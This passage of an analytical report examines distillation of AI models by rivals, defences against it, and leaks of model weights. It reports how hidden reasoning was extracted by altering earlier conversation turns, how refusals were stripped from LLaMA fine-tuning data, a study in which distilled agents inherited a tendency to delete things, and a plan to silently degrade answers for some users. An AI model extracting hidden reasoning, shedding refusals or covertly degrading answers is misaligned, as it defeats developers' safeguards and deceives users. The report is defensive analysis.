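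A useful set of examples can also be much smaller than 16 million exchanges. Buying R1's 4.3 billion tokens from a rival at $15 per million would cost about $65,000, or $260,000 if the buyer had to discard three out of four answers. DeepSeek, which had its own teacher model, spent about $10,000 on computing to produce the same tokens. A company that can afford to train a large model could afford any of these sums, so higher prices alone are unlikely to prevent distillation.

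### How many months it saves

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much time distillation saves. Epoch AI comes closest, with a rough estimate of how much computing power it saves. Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed severalfold but not tenfold, so a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power could make up only part of the gap.

The evidence for this is thin, as Epoch AI admits. R1's distilled students needed several times less computing on the science test and saved far more on mathematics, but a developer needs a model that is good at everything. The open model Olmo 3 beat its peers with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the improvements in its method. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they came from, and people preferred the full GPT-5 to its mini version only 56%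 of the time. But OpenAI can see its own models' probabilities and reasoning, which a rival can't.

A saving in computing can be converted into time. If better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply a follower's effective computing power by *G* each year, then a *k*-fold saving brings its model forward by

months saved = 12 × ln *k* / ln *G*.

The growth rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

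| Saving in computing | *G* = 4 | *G* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 times | 9.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 5 times | 13.9 months | 8.4 months |

These figures are probably too high, because they rest on the assumption that only a lack of computing power holds the follower back. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process that still requires a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs. A follower cut off from closed models could also distil an open one. Lambert reports that the strongest teacher is often not the best one, and that teams building open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. So using a *closed* rival's answers must save less time than distillation in general does.

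Any estimate from almost nothing to about six months seems defensible for how much distillation has shortened open models' lag in general ability. Open models trailed by four months on average in early 2026, so if distillation shortened the lag by six months, it would have been ten months without it.

Distillation also can't start until the follower has access to the teacher. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, on top of the time needed to collect data and decide how to use it. If a developer shares a model only with trusted partners, outsiders can't distil it, so distillation doesn't shorten the defenders' window. Outsiders can begin once the developer sells access, which gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to delay the sale even if its filters are good.

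Developers also learn from each other without using each other's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing little more than the broad outline of its design, though its average accuracy was 80% against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek raised an early version of R1 from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. To check that its method did not depend on copied reasoning traces, it repeated the training on a small model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed. That model reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. A distilled model of similar size, built on a newer base, scored 55.5%.

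### The argument over its importance

In September 2026 three US security agencies, including the NSA, published an advisory accusing Chinese developers of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory's claim that the campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The evidence it reports is mostly about scale: billions of tokens, millions of requests and elaborate ways of hiding them. This shows that the companies thought the American models' answers were worth having, but not how much worse their own models would have been without them.

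Other critics of the Chinese developers claim less. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, says in Just Security that theft by distillation is "part of the reason" for the developers' rapid progress. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, recommends stronger protection against distillation, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of copying.

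The timing of the scores gives the claim little support. SCSP estimated from Epoch's index that the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November. According to the advisory, the campaigns had begun by late 2024, so most of the catching up came before the period the agencies describe, and the gap grew while the campaigns were under way. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and export controls on chips may have widened the gap in 2025 by more than distillation could narrow it.

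Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. A few years ago, fine-tuning on good answers produced most of the improvement over a base model, but reinforcement learning now accounts for a growing share. He thinks distillation is still useful mainly for getting a model started in a subject where it is weak, such as research-level physics. He also argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though the advisory lists it among the models K3 was distilled from. Both claims could be true, since K3's developer could have collected Fable 5's answers too late for them to help much.

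The public evidence therefore doesn't support calling copying "the core of the strategy". The experiments better support the view that copying makes a useful contribution, which is larger in some subjects than others. The agencies may have classified evidence that would change this conclusion, such as a developer's internal comparison of models trained with and without a rival's answers.

### Whether safeguards carry over

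Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. Filters and account bans certainly don't carry over, because they are part of the service rather than the model, and the only trace they leave in the outputs used for training is missing answers. DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much such safeguards can matter. R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of test questions with its filter on and 25.2% with it off. When jailbreaks were added, the figures were 4.3% with the filter and 85.9% without it.

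Refusals can carry over because they are text like any other answer. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations, and learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Whether refusals carry over depends on how the distiller filters the training data. A distiller who keeps only correct solutions to problems will discard refusals as useless, perhaps without meaning to make the model more dangerous. Taori and colleagues said they had not designed adequate safety measures for Alpaca, and they later took down its public demonstration, partly because the content filters were inadequate.

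A student model can also inherit unsafe behavior. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), models distilled from an agent that tended to delete things did so themselves 35.5% of the time, averaged over three training runs, compared with 1.2% at baseline. The runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but it also appeared in larger models. A developer that copies a rival's model may therefore also copy faults it wasn't looking for. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues in a memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that models built on such "fragile foundations" deserve little trust. That gives customers reason to be careful, but an unreliable model can still be useful to a criminal who can try again.

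If the follower publishes its model's weights, others can easily remove any refusals that carried over from the rival's model, so those refusals do little to extend the time defenders have to prepare. They matter more when the follower keeps the model on its own servers.

### Exploit writing as a possible limit

Safeguards on the teacher may also limit what a student can learn. Kimi K3, which US officials describe as a distilled model, did well on general tests but was far worse than the leading American models at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be Anthropic's filters, which block advanced hacking requests. A collection of Claude's answers would therefore contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit writing. The government testers switched those filters off for the American models, so they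 measured a skill that a distiller could not easily have copied.

This fits the finding that imitation improves a model on what the data covers and little else. Hinton's student model could recognise a digit it had never seen, but only because it had the teacher model's full probabilities, which someone buying only text output doesn't get. Open models' longer lag in hacking (six to seven months) than in general ability (four months) suggests the same.

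But open models can be slow to catch up even in subjects that no filter protects. Epoch AI found them about 7 months behind on a test of whether models can understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Exploit writing may take followers longer because it is hard, whether or not they can buy examples. A better test would compare a skill protected by filters with an unprotected one of similar difficulty, in student models whose training data is known.

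Any protection from this limit is probably temporary. A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write exploits, much as DeepSeek did for mathematics. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per exploit. If a model's hacking answers are blocked, a follower has to train the skill into its own model. That may give defenders some extra months, but it doesn't keep the skill out of open models.

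## Detecting and limiting unauthorised distillation

Tens of thousands of variations on the same request, from hundreds of accounts that behave alike, suggest that someone is collecting training data. A developer couldn't infer this from a single request, such as one for help with data analysis. Most of the evidence of unauthorised distillation consists of such patterns in American companies' records, which outsiders can't inspect.

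### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

American developers gave more detail in early 2026. Google documented attempts to copy its Gemini models and said that such attacks had increased over the preceding year, as Just Security also reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios. Anthropic published figures for each company, covering about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

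| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek attracts the most attention but has by far the fewest exchanges, at 150,000. That is less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train the smaller versions of R1. MiniMax's total is 16 times the size of that training set.

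Concluding that a suspicious account was used to copy a model requires several inferences. Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns who was behind the accounts. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms.

The evidence about purpose is more mixed. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship, which is hard to explain except as training material. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, though ordinary customers also switch to better models quickly. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so an engineer there who only wanted help with code would also be breaking its rules. US security agencies say that MiniMax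 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary use. Anthropic says the volume and structure of the requests differed from normal use, and that it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The accusers also have a stake in these claims. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In the same February post, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. It also said that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement. However, Anthropic also has reasons not to expose or block distillation, since announcing that 24,000 fraudulent accounts got past its checks is embarrassing and blocking them means turning away paying customers.

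### Checking the joint advisory

The most detailed accusations so far are in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists American models that the companies allegedly copied, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies have not published the records behind these conclusions, but outsiders can check some of the dates.

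According to the agencies, DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, when at least nine of the twelve were not yet available. However, DeepSeek kept both names for later versions:

| American model | Released | Next DeepSeek release in the V3 or R1 series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
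| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

Later versions can therefore explain the claim about V3. DeepSeek had two months to train V3.2 on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and longer to train it on answers from GPT-5. Later versions can't explain the claim about R1, because DeepSeek last updated R1 ten weeks before GPT-5 came out. This explanation also doesn't fit the agencies' dates, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after mid-2025. The agencies probably combined evidence from a longer campaign and gave the wrong end date.

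Some other entries are odd. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to use it. The agencies also say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert's doubts about this look reasonable, since the US export order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 of the 34 days before K3's launch on 16 July.

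Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, picks out the attack on DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million as the advisory's sharpest line. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. It is certainly not the full cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek had said that it covered only the official training run and not earlier research. The bill for distilled answers would probably change it little. At the 9 cents per exchange assumed earlier, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would cost

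150,000 × $0.09 = $13,500,

or about 0.2% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have made many more requests that Anthropic didn't detect, and may have used other companies' models more heavily. But the main saving would be in research, which the $5.6 million never included.

None of these problems refutes the main accusation, which the companies' own reports support. But they are a good reason not to use the advisory to work out which American model contributed to which Chinese one, or when.

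### What the accused reply

Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory. In response to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek said that V3's data came from crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Shepparton News. This is possible, since the web contains a lot of text that people have generated with ChatGPT. But DeepSeek's answer covers only V3 and OpenAI, not whether it used Claude for later models.

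China's government has both denied the accusation and defended the practice. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary, notes that the ministry's first statement, about Kimi K3, flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused American companies of distilling many Chinese models and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acts against Chinese companies.

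The point about American companies is partly fair, because distillation is a normal technique and not every use of it is theft. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. The dispute is about permission and fraudulent accounts, and the ministry addressed neither. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the reply did not address the allegations against each company or the claim that they bought premium subscriptions in bulk. The companies' silence isn't an admission, since a company that might face sanctions has little to gain from discussing the details.

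Politics may have influenced both governments' statements. The advisory came out shortly before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

### Finding and banning accounts

Monitoring for coordinated accounts burdens honest users least, because they never notice it. A developer can look for groups of accounts that share payment details, send similar requests or are active at the same hours, and then ban the whole group. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions used far more heavily than one person could manage.

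Banning accounts helps, but it rarely stops unauthorised distillation for good. Anthropic found a single reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing banned ones. Faster bans reduce what each account can collect. The financial journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has since banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

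Resellers make it hard to tell copiers from other users. Lawfare says their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, who pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some resellers also sell records of these customers' conversations to Chinese developers for distillation. Banning such a reseller therefore protects ordinary users from having their conversations sold, but it also cuts off people who were only using the models for their own work.

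Stricter checks on new customers also burden legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Students and small companies must now prove more before they can use the model.

### Hiding the reasoning

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models, and most closed developers do this by hiding the reasoning trace or showing only a summary of it.

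Anthropic measured the effect of hiding a model's detailed reasoning by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning reportedly scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8%.

The size of the difference depends on the student's score before it learned anything from Claude. If the student began at 70%, the summaries added only 1.8 of a possible 10.4 points, so hiding the reasoning removed most of the benefit, but if it began at 60%, they added 11.8 of a possible 20.4 points, and more than half of the benefit remained.

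Hiding a model's chain of reasoning also hurts honest users. A programmer can't see where the reasoning went wrong, and a researcher can't check whether the summary is faithful to it.

### Fixing the context around the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning is harder when the model needs it again later in the conversation. Anthropic's API encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer as a "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so Claude can continue from where it stopped. But people found they could sometimes get Claude to print the hidden text by changing earlier parts of the conversation.

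Under the remedy described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API checks that each block of Claude's reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then continues without seeing its earlier reasoning. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes stolen transcripts less useful and protects private information in transcripts that leak.

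The check causes trouble for some legitimate programs that run long tasks, because they often shorten the earlier conversation to save space, or add and remove tools partway through. Their developers have to switch to methods that Anthropic supports. Removing the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, which the customer pays for.

Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with new customers. On models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the rule applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because most of the abuse came from new accounts. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all API accounts. It doesn't affect people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps, and some customers may save money because unchanged conversations are cheaper to process.

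### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic also runs a classifier, a program that judges whether a request is an attempt to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it works in two stages and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so it wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand legitimate cases. Even at that rate, the likelihood that a flagged customer is legitimate depends on how many copiers there are.

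Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which a fraction *b* belong to copiers. A detector flags a fraction *s* of the copiers and a fraction *f* of the honest accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are honest is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*].

With *f* = 0.1% and an assumed *s* of 90%, this gives:

| Copiers' accounts in the million | Copiers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
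|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 24,000 | 21,600 | 976 | 4% |

The detector flags about a thousand honest accounts in every row. Nearly every flag is correct when there are 24,000 copiers, the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report, but more than half are wrong when there are 1,000. If bans reduce the number of copiers, each later flag is therefore less likely to be correct, even though the detector has not changed.

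A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With 1,000 copiers, an equally accurate second check would clear all but about one of the 999 honest accounts flagged by the first, and still catch 810 copiers. In practice the mistakes overlap. For example, both checks may flag a university group that studies how models reason.

If the 0.1% applies to requests rather than accounts, a customer who sends 1,000 legitimate requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. Blocking one request is a small nuisance, so an error rate that is tolerable for blocking requests may be much too high for banning accounts.

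Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It also sets stricter limits on accounts that keep sending such requests. Charging makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but honest customers also pay when their requests are wrongly blocked.

### Altering the answers

The three agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. A developer might change the reasoning text so that it still leads to a correct answer but works poorly for training a student model. Researchers have tried to do this without making the original model worse. If the changes look unnatural, though, the copier will notice and discard the answers, and other customers will trust the model less.

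Secretly making answers worse harms the honest customers in the table above much more than blocking their requests does. A customer whose request is blocked can complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a worse answer may put it into a product or a scientific paper.

Anthropic makes its measures against distillation visible to users, but it planned to act secretly in a related case. In June 2026 Willison (2026) quoted its plan to limit, without telling users, how well Fable 5 helped them develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced a silent measure of this kind. Outsiders can't check these figures if users can't tell when the measure is active. For distillation, visible blocking seems better unless the developer is nearly certain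 who the customer is.

### Sharing information, and copiers who go elsewhere

A copier who spreads requests over several companies may look like a small customer to each. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and the agencies want the whole industry to do the same. But if companies block customers flagged by others without checking for themselves, one company's mistake could cut a customer off from every leading model at once.

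In October, Anthropic reported what it called early evidence that its new defences had reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

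That is a large reduction, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about. Suppose it was detecting 90% of the copying and cut that part by 99%. If the undetected 10% continued as before, total copying fell by only about 89%. The figure also concerns reasoning, so copiers may still be collecting final answers. Nobody has yet shown that the reduction made any rival's next model worse or delayed its release.

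Even a small amount of distillation that gets past a developer's defences could matter for misuse, since a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers were enough to improve a model on one narrow test. Anthropic says that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If so, blocking dangerous answers may help defenders more than reducing the total number of tokens copiers collect.

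Copiers can also turn to a less protected model. Anthropic admits that this could undo one company's efforts, and it published its methods partly to persuade others to adopt similar ones. When several models are about equally good, a copier probably loses little by switching, so the least careful developer determines how much copying is possible.

Competition discourages developers from blocking distillers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, and that doing nothing would have been easier. At an average of $9 per million tokens, halfway between the $3 and $15 used earlier, each trillion tokens would bring in $9 million. A developer that blocks distillers loses that income, while all the leading developers benefit when imitators are slowed down. A rival that does nothing can also gain the refused customers.

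While only one model has a particular capability, imitators have no other model to distil it from. If the developer sells access to that model, its own defences can delay copying without anyone else's help. This delay matters most to defenders early on, before other developers catch up. Once a rival sells the same capability with weaker protection, the first developer's defences no longer give defenders much extra time.

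## Documented leaks and thefts of weights and trade secrets

Anyone who gets a copy of a model's weights has the whole model and doesn't need to imitate it by training on its answers. Weights have leaked several times, mostly those of models that developers had already shared with outsiders. No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed language model. People have taken other things from leading developers, such as source code and chip designs, which could help a rival build its own model sooner.

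### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published a paper on how it trained them but offered the weights only to researchers, for non-commercial use. Meta approved applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. Successful applicants downloaded the files to their own machines, so Meta then depended on them to keep the files private.

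*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package. The link led to a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, with no central server to shut down. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Meta used copyright notices to get some copies taken down from ordinary websites, but the notices did not affect the torrent. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

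| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and invites researchers to apply |
| 3 March | A 4chan user posts the link to the weights |
| 10 March | Georgi Gerganov publishes llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a laptop |
| 13 March | The Stanford team announces Alpaca |
| 30 March | A team from several universities announces Vicuna |
| 5 May | The company MosaicML publishes MPT-7B, a similar model with an open licence |
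| 15 May | Eric Hartford explains how to fine-tune models without refusals |
| 6 June | Two US senators write to Meta |
| 18 July | Meta publishes Llama 2 |

LLaMA spread quickly in part because it was small. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the 13-billion-weight version needs 26 gigabytes of memory. Gerganov's program rounded the weights to about 4 bits each, which cut the requirement to 6.5 gigabytes plus some overhead. The rounding made the model slightly worse but let it fit on an ordinary laptop.

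Hobbyists repeated the Alpaca experiment on home graphics cards within days. The Vicuna team fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT, for around $300. To respect Meta's licence, the team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Anyone with Meta's weights, whether an approved researcher or someone with the leaked copy, could add the differences to them to get a working model. In May the programmer Eric Hartford deleted refusals and moral lectures from the training data of another LLaMA-based model, retrained the model, and published instructions for others to do the same.

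Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. They worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They wrote that LLaMA produced a message pretending to be someone's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to write. Their press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), described Meta's vetting as apparently minimal.

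In March, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility with openness. When the senators' letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, VentureBeat reported. Some experts in the same article saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and Llama 2 followed in July.

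The leak may have made that decision easier. In an internal memo that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published in May, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the one clear winner from the leak, because outsiders were now improving its technology for free. But Meta had already published the weights of smaller language models in 2022, before the leak.

The dates give a rough idea of how much time the leak removed. Counting from Meta's announcement, the leak came on day 7, MPT-7B on day 70 and Llama 2 on day 144. MosaicML judged MPT-7B about equal to the smallest LLaMA, so for a model of that size

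*W* = min(144, 70, 7) = 7 days,

and without the leak the window would have been 70 days. The larger versions had no open rival until late May, when an institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B, so for those the leak saved outsiders nearly three months. This assumes that the other developers would have kept to the same dates. Some of them were responding to the excitement about LLaMA and might otherwise have published later, in which case the leak removed more time.

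It is much less clear that defenders lost anything important. LLaMA could write convincing spam, but so could older models that were already free to download. The Washington Post found people using LLaMA for sexual role-play chatbots. WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of that summer, was evidently built without LLaMA. It ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, according to the security firm SlashNext. No serious crime has been publicly traced to the leaked weights, although someone running a model at home leaves investigators little evidence.

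There is no sign that a competitor leaked LLaMA. A rival company that wanted the model for an advantage would have kept it private, or applied for access through a friendly academic. Of all the cases, this leak most clearly shortened the time before a capability became widely available, but competition probably had little to do with it.

### NovelAI and Miqu

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, launched a model for anime-style images on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder broke into its GitHub account and took source code. The company announced the breach the next day, and the model's weights were soon on file-sharing networks too. Nobody has publicly established the intruder's identity or motive, but a competitor is an unlikely suspect because the intruder gave the files away.

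Anyone with a gaming computer could run the stolen model, and hobbyists blended it into many of the anime models that followed. But NovelAI had built it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which had already been free for six weeks, so the theft gave the public a better anime image generator rather than a new kind of ability. NovelAI's paid service already allowed sexual images, so the leak did more to remove the subscription fee than to remove a safeguard. Some of the abusive imagery described earlier may come from models derived from this one, but the published counts don't separate images by model.

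On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. People noticed that it answered much like one of the closed models of the French developer Mistral. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had finished the model's main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released its first public model, so the weights stayed private for four months.

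Mensch joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file. The leaked copy had been compressed by rounding its weights, as LLaMA had been to run on laptops. Users soon converted it back into a form they could fine-tune, but they could not recover the lost precision. Miqu was among the best models people could run at home, but Alibaba published Qwen1.5-72B, an open model of similar size and ability, about a week later. The leak therefore probably made a model of this ability available only days sooner, and no notable misuse is known to have followed.

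Competition played a clearer role here, though it did not motivate the leaker. Mensch said Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 so that it could start working with selected customers quickly. In its hurry to win business, the young company sent its weights to other companies' machines, and an employee at one of them passed the weights on.

Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Miqu all leaked after their developers had given the files to outsiders. The arithmetic is the same as for developers deciding independently whether to publish. If 1,000 people have a file and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is

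1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

Careful vetting helps, but it has to make each recipient far less likely to leak the file. If each has a 0.02% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is still 18%. Giving the file to fewer people, or to no one outside the developer, is more dependable.

### Getting into Mythos Preview

Anthropic let its partners use Claude Mythos Preview through a service instead of sending them the weights, which limited the damage when outsiders gained access.

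A handful of people in a private Discord group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access to some of its systems. The group guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's past naming habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later.

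The group had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. Tech Brew (2026) relays that its members were "building simple websites", and that one claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

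Nobody is reported to have copied the weights, although Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline calls this a leak of the model. Anthropic could close the route once it was found, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. But for two weeks, at least a few unapproved people could use a capability that Anthropic was withholding to give defenders a head start. If those people had wanted to write exploits, they would have faced defenders with no head start, and they might have been able to share their access or sell what they found.

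David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His further conclusion that China must already have got in is a guess. A chat group's success makes it more plausible that an intelligence service could have done the same, but doesn't show that one did.

Curiosity seems a more likely motive than competition. But Anthropic wanted to help defenders, which required giving many people access. The contractor's role shows how far access can extend beyond the partners a developer announces.

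### Secrets that leave with employees

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of information about Google's computers, not its models. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

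The indictment says that Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He also had a colleague scan his entry badge at a Google building while he was in China. Google noticed suspicious uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged the theft of 105 trade secrets, in documents totalling over 14,000 pages, which is more than the press release describes.

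Competition was clearly part of the motive. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In November 2023 he pitched his start-up to investors in Beijing (The Wire China, 2026), and the Justice Department says he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, promising to help the country reach the international level in computing power. The jury convicted him of espionage, which means it found that he intended to benefit the Chinese state, but not that the state recruited him.

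Designs like these could help a company train its own model sooner or more cheaply, which would shorten *C*, the follower's building time, but they don't give anyone a dangerous model to run. There is no public evidence that Ding's company ever built the supercomputer, so the theft may not have shortened *C*.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he stole trade secrets to take to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports the allegation that he took xAI's "entire code base". A judge issued a restraining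 order in September, and by then Li also faced a possible criminal case.

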